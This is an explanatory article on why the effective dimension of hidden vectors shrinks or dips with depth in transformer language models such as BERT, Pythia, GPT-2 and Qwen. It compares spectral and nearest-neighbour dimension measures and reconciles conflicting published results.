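# How and why the effective dimension of hidden representations shrinks with depth in transformer language models

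## What effective dimension means and how it is measured

Effective dimension is a general name for any count of the directions that a set of vectors uses substantially. For example, a thousand arrows that all point roughly north have an effective dimension close to one, while a thousand arrows that point every way across a flat field have an effective dimension of two. Researchers apply such counts to the vectors that a transformer language model computes as text passes through its layers. Plotting the count against layer number gives a depth profile. Many published profiles go down, which means that vectors in deep layers use fewer directions than vectors near the input. Others rise before they fall, or barely change. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between models, but a good deal of it comes from measurement, because researchers use "dimension" for half a dozen formulas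 and apply them to matrices built in quite different ways.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examines five models in which this hidden vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens of the text and returns a weighted average of their linearly transformed vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token separately.

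Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. The model adds the sublayer's output to what was there before. With $X$ for the matrix that holds one row per token, Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, writes a layer as

$$Z_1 = X + \mathrm{MultiHead}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)), \qquad Z_2 = Z_1 + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(Z_1)).$$

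MultiHead is the attention sublayer, FFN is the MLP, and LayerNorm shifts and rescales each row to mean zero and standard deviation one before it enters the sublayer. The vector to which each sublayer adds its output is called the residual stream, a term that Cheng and colleagues credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Most depth profiles describe the residual stream at the end of each layer, after one attention update and one MLP update.

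Each layer adds its output to the residual stream and cannot overwrite what is already there, so a large component added by an early layer stays until a later layer adds its opposite. LayerNorm acts only on the copy that goes into the sublayer, so it does not stop the vectors in the stream from growing longer. The original BERT instead normalises after each addition, which keeps lengths from building up in the same way.

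BERT is an encoder and Llama a decoder, and the difference lies in one term of the attention formula. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, give the weights as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are two linear transformations of the token vectors, $d_k$ is their width, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a decoder the mask $M$ sets the weight on every later token to zero, because the training task is to predict the next token. An encoder has no such mask. It trains on filling in hidden words, with the text on both sides available. So in a decoder only the last token's vector can carry information about the whole text, and the first token's vector depends on nothing except the first token.

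### Counting directions from singular values

Suppose a researcher collects $N$ hidden vectors of $D$ entries each at one layer and stacks them as the rows of a representation matrix $Z$. The singular value decomposition of $Z$ finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered so that the rows have as much of their total squared length as possible along the first, as much of the rest as possible along the second, and so on. The squared singular value $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared length along direction $i$, and

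$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

is that direction's share. When the researcher has subtracted the average row first, the directions are the principal components of the data and the shares are shares of variance.

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is nearly useless on real activations, because even slight noise makes all of them non-zero. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, give the example of two strongly correlated Gaussian variables. The covariance matrix has rank two, although almost all the spread lies along a single line. A sensible measure of dimension should be slightly above one in this case, and several formulas give such a value.

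$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} \qquad \text{(participation ratio)}$$

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad \text{(matrix-based entropy)}$$

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1} \qquad \text{(stable rank)}$$

$$k_{90} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge 0.9\Big\} \qquad \text{(components for 90\% of variance)}$$

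Entropy is a logarithm, so $e^H$ is the quantity to compare with the other measures. When variance is split equally among $K$ directions, the participation ratio, the exponentiated entropy and the stable rank all equal $K$. Terminology varies between papers. Yadav (2026), *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses "effective dimension" for the participation ratio, and Vera (2026), *Intention Collapse*, uses "effective dimensionality" for the same measure. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from data tables, uses "effective dimensionality" for the 90% count.

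Three of these formulas belong to one family. Skean and colleagues define the entropy with an adjustable order $\alpha$,

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln \sum_i p_i^\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes $H$. At $\alpha = 2$ its exponential is exactly the participation ratio, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the stable rank. Low orders give small singular values more say in the result, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out for a closely related family. The exponential of $S_\alpha$ never rises with $\alpha$, which yields a fixed order for any matrix:

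$$\mathrm{sr} \le \mathrm{PR} \le e^{H} \le \mathrm{rank}.$$

The 90% count is not part of the family, and it can change sharply when the distribution of variance hardly changes. If one direction holds 91% of the variance, the count is 1. If that direction's share falls to 89% and the remaining 11% is spread evenly over 110 other directions, the count is 11.

If a matrix has four squared singular values, 97, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The participation ratio is $1/(0.9409 + 0.0003) = 1.06$, and the entropy $H$ is 0.168, so $e^H = 1.18$. The table gives these and the other measures, both before and after removing the largest direction.

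| Measure | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | 1 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 3 |
| Exponentiated matrix-based entropy | 1.18 | 3 |
| Participation ratio, singular values not squared | 1.65 | 3 |
| Exponentiated entropy, singular values not squared | 2.23 | 3 |

When one of four directions dominates, the other three have little effect on any measure that squares the values. If all four values start at 1, the participation ratio is 4. If the first then grows to 97, the ratio drops to 1.06, even though the other three are unchanged. A falling curve can therefore mean that many directions are shrinking or that one is growing. To tell which, a researcher has to look at the singular values themselves, or remove the top direction and measure again.

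The last row of the table is the effective rank as Roy and Vetterli defined it. They divide each singular value, unsquared, by the sum of all of them,

$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big).$$

Later authors have not kept to this definition. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024), for instance, credits Roy and Vetterli with an entropy of normalised eigenvalues. The two versions are easy to confuse because the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are, up to a constant factor, the squared singular values of the centred data. In the example, applying the 2007 definition to the data matrix gives 2.23, while applying it to $Z^\top Z$ gives 1.18. Hadfield's dimension has the form of a participation ratio but uses unsquared singular values, which is why it gives 1.65.

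Whether the singular values are squared can change the direction of an inequality. Citing Roy and Vetterli for effective rank, Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that it is never larger than $e^H$. The example refutes this, since its effective rank is 2.23 and its $e^H$ is 1.18. Their proof rescales the singular values and their squares so that each list sums to one, but then treats each entry in the second list as the square of the matching entry in the first, which no longer holds after rescaling. The correct inequality is $e^H \le \mathrm{erank}$ for every matrix, because squaring widens the ratio between any two unequal entries (here from about 9.8 to 1 up to 97 to 1), and a more uneven list has lower entropy. The error doesn't affect the measured curves in *Layer by Layer*, which plot the entropy directly. From here on, entropy, participation ratio and effective rank all refer to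 squared singular values unless marked "unsquared".

### Counting coordinates from nearest neighbours

Singular values measure how far data spreads along straight directions, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. For example, the points on a sheet of paper rolled into a spiral spread along three directions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any of them, so their intrinsic dimension is two. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

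The most common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, built from only two distances per point. Let $r_1$ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest, and take the ratio

$$\mu = \frac{r_2}{r_1}.$$

Assume that the points lie on a surface of dimension $d$ with even density as far as the second neighbour. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has a volume proportional to $r_1^d$, and the shell between the first and the second neighbour has a volume proportional to $r_2^d - r_1^d$. Under the assumption these two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Their quotient is $\mu^d - 1$, in which the unknown density cancels, and a short integration gives

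$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

In $d$ dimensions, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as their nearest. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, 7% farther in ten dimensions, and 0.7% farther in a hundred.

To estimate $d$, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, plot $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln \mu$, where $F$ is the observed fraction of ratios up to $\mu$, and take the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin. On 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet, they obtained 2.01. They also chose to drop the largest tenth of the ratios. On a heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions, fitting all the ratios gave 6.05, while the trimmed fit gave 22.16.

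Two neighbours make for a very small window, and at small distances noise looks like extra dimensions. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, worked out the distribution for neighbours of any order. Their estimator, GRIDE, is commonly run with the ratio

$$\mu_k = \frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}, \qquad f(\mu_k) = \frac{d\,(\mu_k^d - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu_k^{(2k-1)d+1}},$$

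where $B$ is the beta function. A computer searches for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting $k=1$ brings back TwoNN, and raising $k$ widens the neighbourhood without discarding any points. The published version, *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (2022), has a neat demonstration. It takes 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three-dimensional space, whose true dimension is 1, and adds noise to all three coordinates. TwoNN gives 2.99. GRIDE gives 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 with the 750th and 1,500th.

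None of these four numbers is wrong, because the cloud is three-dimensional at close range and one-dimensional at larger scales. An intrinsic dimension therefore needs to be reported with the scale at which it was measured. Cheng and colleagues choose the scale by varying $k$ for each model, text collection and layer, then picking by eye a value in a range where the estimate stays roughly constant.

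Spectral estimates of dimension can be lower or higher than neighbour-based ones. For a long thin cloud of points in a plane, a neighbour-based estimate is about 2, while a spectral estimate is closer to 1. Hadfield shows 1,000 points in a plane with a TwoNN estimate of 1.94 and an unsquared participation ratio of 1.51, and suggests calling the first local and the second global. A single curve that winds through fifty perpendicular directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio may be near 50. The two kinds of estimate can therefore give depth profiles with different shapes, even for identical vectors. Neighbour-based estimators also have their own biases, notably a tendency to come out too low when the true dimension is high.

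### Which vectors go into the matrix

The choice of rows probably matters more than the choice of formula. A within-prompt measurement uses all the token vectors of a single text, while an across-prompt measurement uses one vector from each of many texts. Skean and colleagues compute both, calling them prompt entropy and dataset entropy. For dataset entropy, they average the token vectors of each text. Cheng and colleagues take the last token of each of 10,000 sequences, because only the last token in a decoder has access to the full sequence. Vera also uses the last position, over 200 test problems at a time.

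The within-prompt and across-prompt counts can differ by any amount. If all the tokens in each of 1,000 texts point the same way, and each text's direction is at right angles to all the others, the within-prompt count is 1 and the across-prompt count is 1,000. If instead each text's 20 tokens spread over 20 directions but all the texts end in the same last vector, the within-prompt count is 20 and the across-prompt count is 1. A model could therefore show a deep dip in one count and a peak in the other at the same layer. Comparing curves from different papers without checking which count each one shows is likely to cause confusion.

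Hidden vectors often share a common offset, which counts as a direction, sometimes the largest, unless it is removed by centring (subtracting the average row). Vera, Yadav, Hadfield and *When Does Depth Help?* all centre before taking singular values, while Skean and colleagues define their entropy on $ZZ^\top$ without centring. If the value of 97 in the worked example comes from an offset that all rows share, centring removes it and every measure goes from its value in the left column to 3. Centring does not affect TwoNN and GRIDE, because shifting all points equally leaves the distances between them unchanged.

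Centring does not help when the large direction comes from one token. If the whole 97 comes from a single row of a 100-token text, subtracting the mean lowers it only to $97 \times (1 - 1/100) = 96.03$, and the participation ratio is 1.06 before and after. Only leaving that row out restores the value of 3. In many decoders the first token has such an oversized vector, and including or excluding it can determine the shape of a within-prompt curve. The same token distorts measurements across prompts less. Last-token measurements exclude it whenever the text has more than one token. If the measurement instead averages over each text, and every text begins with the same special token, that token adds the same offset to all texts of equal length, and centring removes it.

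Sample size also limits the effective dimension that can be measured. $N$ vectors span at most $N$ directions, and $N$ centred vectors span at most $N-1$, because the deviations from a mean sum to zero. The effective dimension measured on a 20-token text therefore cannot exceed 20 (19 after centring), however wide the model. This limit rises with text length, and Skean and colleagues found that the raw within-prompt entropy also rises with text length in Pythia-410M, a small decoder. Dividing the entropy by $\ln N$, its largest possible value when $N$ does not exceed $D$, makes curves for texts of different lengths roughly comparable.

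The ceiling distorts results well before they reach it. For Gaussian data the participation ratio of a sample follows, to a good approximation,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

With 200 vectors, a true value of 10 is measured as 9.5, which is a small error, but 100 is measured as 67 and 1,000 as 167. A tenfold drop from 1,000 to 100 between two layers would therefore look like a 2.5-fold drop. Vera, whose estimates cannot exceed 199, repeated the measurement on subsamples of 25, 50, 100 and 150 problems and found that the main differences between prompting conditions persisted. That supports the comparisons but doesn't show whether the absolute values are accurate. Yadav's 2,000 samples allow a higher maximum. For neighbour-based estimates, a larger sample also packs the points more closely, so a given $k$ covers a smaller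 neighbourhood. Before GRIDE existed, Facco and colleagues used this effect by thinning out the data step by step and looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stayed stable.

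## BERT and other encoders: a steady decline by one measure, little change by another

BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers in its base version and represents each token as a vector of 768 entries. Two recent studies seem to disagree about it. Hadfield sent samples of 512 token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) through the model, and their dimension fell steadily from about 380 to about 120. Skean and colleagues found that within-prompt entropy stays high at every depth in BERT-base. The studies used different formulas, inputs and numbers of tokens, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

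### A dimension that falls from 380 to 120

Hadfield's measure, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension, is the unsquared participation ratio of the centred data:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

It comes from applying TwoNN to an idealised cloud of points. Suppose the points follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s_k$ along direction $k$. The squared distance between two random points is then $2\sum_k s_k^2 Z_k^2$, where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables. Patnaik, a statistician, showed in 1949 that a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k Z_k^2$ behaves much like a scaled chi-squared variable with

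$$\nu = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

degrees of freedom, and TwoNN applied to such distances returns roughly $\nu$. The weights in the distance formula are $s_k^2$, which would make $\nu$ the ordinary participation ratio. Hadfield's definition puts in $s_k$ instead, so the derivation doesn't really support the formula. The result is still a usable count of directions.

Hadfield drew tokens at random from the vocabulary instead of using text, so each sample is a list of 512 unrelated words and word pieces. The paper does not state whether they entered BERT as one sequence or one at a time. If each token entered alone, it would have had no other tokens to attend to, and the whole decline would come from the layers' weights acting on isolated tokens. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which suggests a single sequence, but that is only a guess.

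Hadfield's explanation of the fall starts from matrix multiplication. Let $a$ and $b$ be the Patnaik-Pearson dimensions of the data and of a square weight matrix, each divided by the width of the vectors. If both matrices are large, have heavy-tailed singular values and lie at random angles to each other, their product has a normalised dimension between $ab$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Two matrices at 0.6 would therefore give something between 0.36 and 0.6. In simulations, adding two matrices, as happens in the residual stream, also gives a dimension close to the smaller one. Twelve layers of this could well produce a steady fall. However, training adjusts the weights to the activations, so random angles are a strong assumption. Other operations also raise the dimension. By Hadfield's fit, the activation function ReLU raises a normalised dimension of 0.1 to about 0.18. The theory therefore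 makes a decline plausible, but it does not predict how much the dimension will change or even whether it will fall.

Hadfield found a different curve in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small decoder with vectors of 1,536 entries. Over 20 random samples of 2,000 tokens each, the average dimension dropped from about 1,200 to about 200 in the early layers, stayed there until about layer 20, and then climbed to about 500. Hadfield describes both models as showing a decrease, but BERT's steady decline and the decoder's sudden drop and partial recovery probably have different causes. Growth in a single direction could explain the decoder's drop. If 1,200 directions have equal singular values and one more grows to 84 times that value, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension falls to 200.

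### Why the entropy can stay high

Hadfield's fall and the high entropy in *Layer by Layer* would be easy to reconcile if entropy tended to give larger counts than the Patnaik-Pearson dimension. It does the opposite. With $p_i$ for the shares of the squared singular values and $q_i$ for the shares of the unsquared ones, a little algebra gives, for any matrix,

$$H = \ln \mathrm{PP} - 2\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

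The sum on the right is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so $e^H$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{PP}$. Skean and colleagues do not subtract the mean, but keeping it adds only one direction and raises $e^H$ by at most 1. On Hadfield's last-layer vectors, $e^H$ would therefore be at most 121.

Entropy does change the scale of the plot. For 512 tokens the largest possible entropy is $\ln 512 = 6.24$. A count of 121 directions corresponds to 77% of that maximum, and a count of 381, the ceiling at the input, corresponds to 95%. Losing two thirds of the directions can therefore appear as a gentle slope near the top of the graph. The slope would look even flatter beside the curve for Pythia, a decoder whose entropy dips strongly in the middle layers. *Layer by Layer* makes this comparison.

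Short texts flatten the curve further. If the true participation ratio of the token vectors falls from 400 to 120, the ratio measured on a 50-token text would fall only from 44 to 35, by the sampling formula for Gaussian data. A within-prompt measurement on short passages would therefore miss most of a decline like the one Hadfield reports. High entropy at all depths rules out a collapse onto a few directions, but it is compatible with a slow loss among hundreds.

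So both results could hold for the same vectors. A third study helps answer the separate question of whether BERT loses two thirds of its directions on ordinary text.

### Principal-component counts in sixteen models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used 54,816 words from 8,415 English sentences to study how language models represent grammar. They kept the vector of each word's last token and counted how many principal components hold 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance at the first, middle and last layers. With this many vectors, the sample size hardly limits the count. The measurement pools words from thousands of sentences, so it differs both from measurements within one prompt and from those across prompts with one vector each.

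BERT-Base needs 461 components to explain 90% of the variance at the first layer, 451 in the middle and 446 at the last layer, a fall of 3%. The number needed for 50% falls from 123 to 88, or by 28%. Variance shifts towards the leading directions, but hundreds of weaker ones are still needed to reach 90%.

These counts also limit what Hadfield's formula could give on the same words. The 50%, 70% and 90% points fix how much variance lies in each stretch of the spectrum, but not how it is distributed within the stretch. Across the range from the most even to the most uneven distribution, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension at the last layer lies between about 370 and 580. By a rough random-matrix estimate, using only 512 of the words would cut this by a third, which still leaves at least twice Hadfield's 120. Since the formula and the sample size together do not account for the gap, most of it must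 come from the input.

Random tokens rarely repeat, whereas a passage of English contains "the" many times. They are also unrelated to one another. In Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that replacing tokens with random ones raises the entropy of the first few layers and has less effect in deeper layers. That would make a decline steeper by raising its starting point, but it doesn't explain why the end point is so low in BERT. Perhaps BERT gives 512 unrelated tokens more similar representations because it can build no context for them. Or perhaps any single sequence would end lower than words pooled from thousands of sentences, since the differences between sentences add directions. One could distinguish these two possibilities by running a real 512-token passage and a shuffled copy through BERT and applying Hadfield's formula at each layer.

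The table shows how far BERT's pattern extends among the other base models in Li and Subramani's study. It omits the instruction-tuned versions, most of which behave similarly.

| Model | Width | 50% of variance: first, middle, last | 90% of variance: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 123, 100, 88 | 461, 451, 446 |
| BERT-Large | 1,024 | 138, 105, 85 | 567, 527, 554 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 1,024 | 196, 133, 29 | 688, 635, 423 |
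| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216, 8, 11 | 1,129, 794, 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373, 240, 35 | 1,722, 2,051, 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404, 310, 41 | 1,772, 2,279, 1,550 |
| GPT-2-Small | 768 | 37, 1, 1 | 402, 1, 3 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1,280 | 24, 1, 95 | 583, 1, 726 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 113, 1, 118 | 838, 1, 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391, 1, 96 | 1,952, 1, 1,925 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184, 1, 9 | 835, 1, 452 |

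Li and Subramani divide the models into two groups. In BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma and Llama, the component count declines gradually. In GPT-2, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo-2, they write, a single component dominates the middle layers before the count rises again. But by their own measurements, OLMo-2 does not fit the second group. Its count is still 2,279 in the middle layer, and it behaves almost exactly like Llama. GPT-2-Small is also an exception, because its count hardly recovers by the last layer.

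In Llama and OLMo-2, the 50% count falls throughout the network, while the 90% count rises by about a fifth or more before it falls. A few directions account for a growing share of the variance while the rest spreads over more directions, and which of these changes the curve shows depends on the threshold. Encoders also differ from one another, with the 50% count falling by 85% in DeBERTa, a later encoder from Microsoft, and by 28% in BERT-Base. The clear split in the table is between models with a dominant component in the middle layers and models without one, and both groups include decoders.

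The Qwen row and Hadfield's DeepSeek curve, which come from models of the same family, both show a deep trough in the middle layers and a partial recovery. The trough reaches 1 by the 90% count but only 200 by the Patnaik-Pearson dimension, because the latter gives much less weight to a dominant direction.

### The shared-component explanation

Researchers had noticed well before these studies that hidden vectors become less varied in direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, picked random words from different sentences and averaged the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If vectors point evenly in all directions, this average is near zero. In BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model, it was above zero at every layer after the input and generally higher in the upper layers. In GPT-2's last layer it was almost 1, so the vectors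 of two random words typically pointed in nearly the same direction.

The obvious explanation is that all the vectors acquire a common component. Write each vector as $x_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the same for every token and the deviations $e_i$ average to zero. $m$ can grow because a bias term in a sublayer adds the same vector to every token, and because attention mixes the tokens' vectors by averaging. If the vectors have length one, their average cosine is approximately $\lVert m \rVert^2$, and the largest uncentred direction accounts for at least that share of the total squared length. An average cosine of 0.99 therefore means the uncentred stable rank is 1.01 or less. The deviations could still be spread across all 768 directions, which would become visible after subtracting the mean.

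Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found that subtracting a single mean from all token vectors is not always enough, because in several models the vectors form separate clusters, each with its own offset. When they subtracted each cluster's mean from its members, the average cosine between different words came close to zero. This shows that much of the apparent alignment comes from the offsets. It does not show that the centered vectors have high dimension, because points scattered evenly on both sides of the origin along a single line also have an average cosine of zero.

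*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured anisotropy in encoders and decoders as the share of squared length that lies along the largest direction after centring. In decoders this share followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers, while in encoders it was more uniform across depth. The one-component middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen fit the decoder pattern, and BERT's nearly constant 90% count fits the encoder pattern.

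Subtracting the mean directly tests the shared-component explanation, which mostly fails for the curves in this section. Hadfield's formula subtracts the mean at every layer, and BERT's dimension still falls from 380 to 120, so the fall must involve changes in the differences between tokens. The entropy in *Layer by Layer* is computed without subtracting the mean, so a large shared component would have lowered it. If the mean accounted for half of the squared length in a 100-token text, the entropy could not exceed 65% of its maximum. BERT's high entropy therefore suggests that its tokens share only a moderate component on ordinary text. Subtracting the mean also doesn't restore a high dimension in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, where one principal component still accounts for at least 90% of the variance.

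A different test, removing the top direction, separates BERT from these decoders. A single direction could produce the fall Hadfield reports in BERT only if it came to hold about 73% of the squared length. On real sentences, the component counts imply that the largest direction holds at most about a third of the variance at the last layer, and hundreds of directions remain after it is removed.

For the decoders with a count of 1, the count doesn't show how much information the components after the first carry, but Li and Subramani's classifiers provide evidence about this. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear classifier identifies a word's grammatical form, one of eight, with 96% accuracy, and picks the right dictionary form out of thousands 61% of the time. One coordinate could hardly support that, so the weaker directions must still carry a good deal of information.

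A direction that remains dominant after centring must take very different values for different words. Li and Subramani connect such directions with extreme activations. The largest single activation reaches about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2, which have no dominant component.

Word position may explain part of this. By default, the tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't add a BOS token before a text, so the first token comes from the first word of the sentence. Llama and Gemma do add a BOS token, but a measurement restricted to words excludes it. With about six or seven measured words per sentence, perhaps one vector in seven comes from a first position. If those vectors are very large and all point the same way, subtracting the mean removes only a seventh of their squared length.

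## Decoder models: the entropy valley and the information bottleneck explanation

Pythia, one of the decoders in which a single component dominates the middle layers, is also the main example in *Layer by Layer*. Skean and colleagues computed its within-prompt entropy after every layer and found a steep drop in the middle of the network followed by a recovery towards the output, a shape researchers call a compression valley. They attribute the valley to left-to-right prediction, which in their view makes the middle layers discard detail. Other groups have since found low entropy in the middle layers of many decoders, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the valley.

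### Entropy curves in Pythia, Mamba and newer models

Skean and colleagues compared Pythia-410M with Mamba-370M, a model of similar size that has no attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads the text in order and updates a running state $h_t$ at each token. In simplified form,

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input vector for token $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and the model learns $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The texts came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Skean and colleagues left out section headings and passages of fewer than 30 tokens.

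Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. It has neither the deep dip nor BERT's high values. One caption in the paper groups Mamba with Pythia as a model with pronounced changes, but its figure covers three measures. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also describes Mamba's entropy as more stable than Pythia's.

Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones have deeper entropy valleys. This comparison is fairly well controlled because all the models were trained on the same data. But the larger models have wider vectors and usually more layers, so the trend doesn't show which of these deepens the valley.

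An average curve can also hide differences between texts. On a collection of medical questions, *Does Representation Matter?* found that the entropies in some middle layers of transformers fall into two separate groups, which did not happen in Mamba. Skean and colleagues tested whether prompt length separated the groups, read prompts from both, and searched for articles that also appear in the Pile, a large training collection. None of these checks explained the split, and the matching articles were spread evenly over the two groups. If the training objective alone caused the valley, it would be hard to explain why the same layer compresses one medical question so much more than another.

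Three studies extend the curves to newer decoders. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers whose vectors best help a small model predict a larger model's next tokens. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares entropy with how well each layer represents wording and meaning. *ShiftRAG* (2026) plots effective rank in decoders used as encoders for document retrieval.

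| Models | Study | Course of the curve with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Goel and colleagues | High at the first layer, sharp drop, then a rise to a peak near layer 27 of 32 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Goel and colleagues | High, low, then high again, with a peak at layer 28 of 36 |
| Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | Rizwan and colleagues | Falls into the middle layers, then rises towards the output |
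| Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | *ShiftRAG* | Falls or stays low in the deeper layers |

An early drop is common, but the recovery is less consistent. Entropy falls from 0.469 at layer 28 to 0.044 at the last layer in Qwen3-4B, and from 0.718 at layer 26 to 0.530 at the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Goel and colleagues computed these values differently from Skean. They kept the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain about the next token, cut them into blocks of 32, and averaged across blocks and across 200 conversations. Each row of the matrix is therefore a mean over many tokens, which cancels much of the variation between them. The curves kept their overall shape after the filtering, so the late decline is probably real, though its size may differ for single prompts.

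*ShiftRAG* seems to contradict the long rise in Llama-3.1-8B, but the two studies use different texts and measures, so the disagreement may not come from the model itself.

### Where in a layer the entropy drops

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy inside the layers: after the normalisation that precedes attention, after attention, after the MLP, and after each residual addition. The normalised vectors and the raw outputs of attention and the MLP showed only mild compression, while entropy dropped markedly after the residual additions. Skean and colleagues conclude that residual connections filter information, and cite theoretical work in which such connections smooth out noise.

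An addition can remove a component only by adding its opposite, so it is not obvious how it could filter anything. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream already contains one very large component, and the output added to it is too small to change the spectrum much. The entropy would then be low after every addition, however varied the output is.

The result for the normalised vectors supports this reading, because LayerNorm gives every token's vector about the same length. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, and one vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. That vector accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the entropy is about 2% of its maximum. When all the vectors have equal length, the entropy reaches its maximum. If a valley nearly disappears under normalisation, much of it must come from unequal lengths, or from a few very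 large coordinates that LayerNorm's learned weights scale down.

This matters for the bottleneck explanation because attention and the MLP take the normalised copy as input. If that copy has high entropy, their inputs are not strongly compressed, even in the middle of the valley.

### Repeated tokens, random tokens and longer prompts

To test how the input affects the entropy valley, Skean and colleagues altered 1,000 WikiText passages and ran them through Pythia-410M. In one test they replaced each token, with probability $p$, by a fixed token from the same passage. At $p = 0.5$, a sentence about gold coins begins "Mint records Mint Mint Mint gold dollars". As $p$ rose, the entropy in the middle layers fell sharply. They take this as a sign that the model detects repetition and encodes it compactly.

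Some of the fall in entropy would happen even without any recognition of the repetition. Pythia encodes position inside attention, so repeated tokens enter the first layer as identical vectors. If a text consists of 100 perpendicular vectors, making 50 of them identical to each other lowers the entropy from 100% to 58% of its maximum before the first layer. The test therefore supports a special role for the middle layers only to the extent that entropy falls more there than at the input.

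Skean and colleagues describe the deeper layers as more robust to noise because random tokens raise the entropy mainly in the first few layers. But when entropy is low, it can barely move even if the representations change. If one direction holds 99% of the squared length, doubling the number of directions that share the remaining 1% raises the entropy by only 0.007, against a maximum of 4.6 for 100 tokens. The deeper layers could therefore carry a lot of the noise without visibly changing the entropy curve.

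The entropy should be just as insensitive to repeated tokens, yet repetition lowers it sharply in the middle layers. So either the largest direction's share in Pythia is well under 99% on these passages, or repetition increases that share. Measuring the singular values would show which is true.

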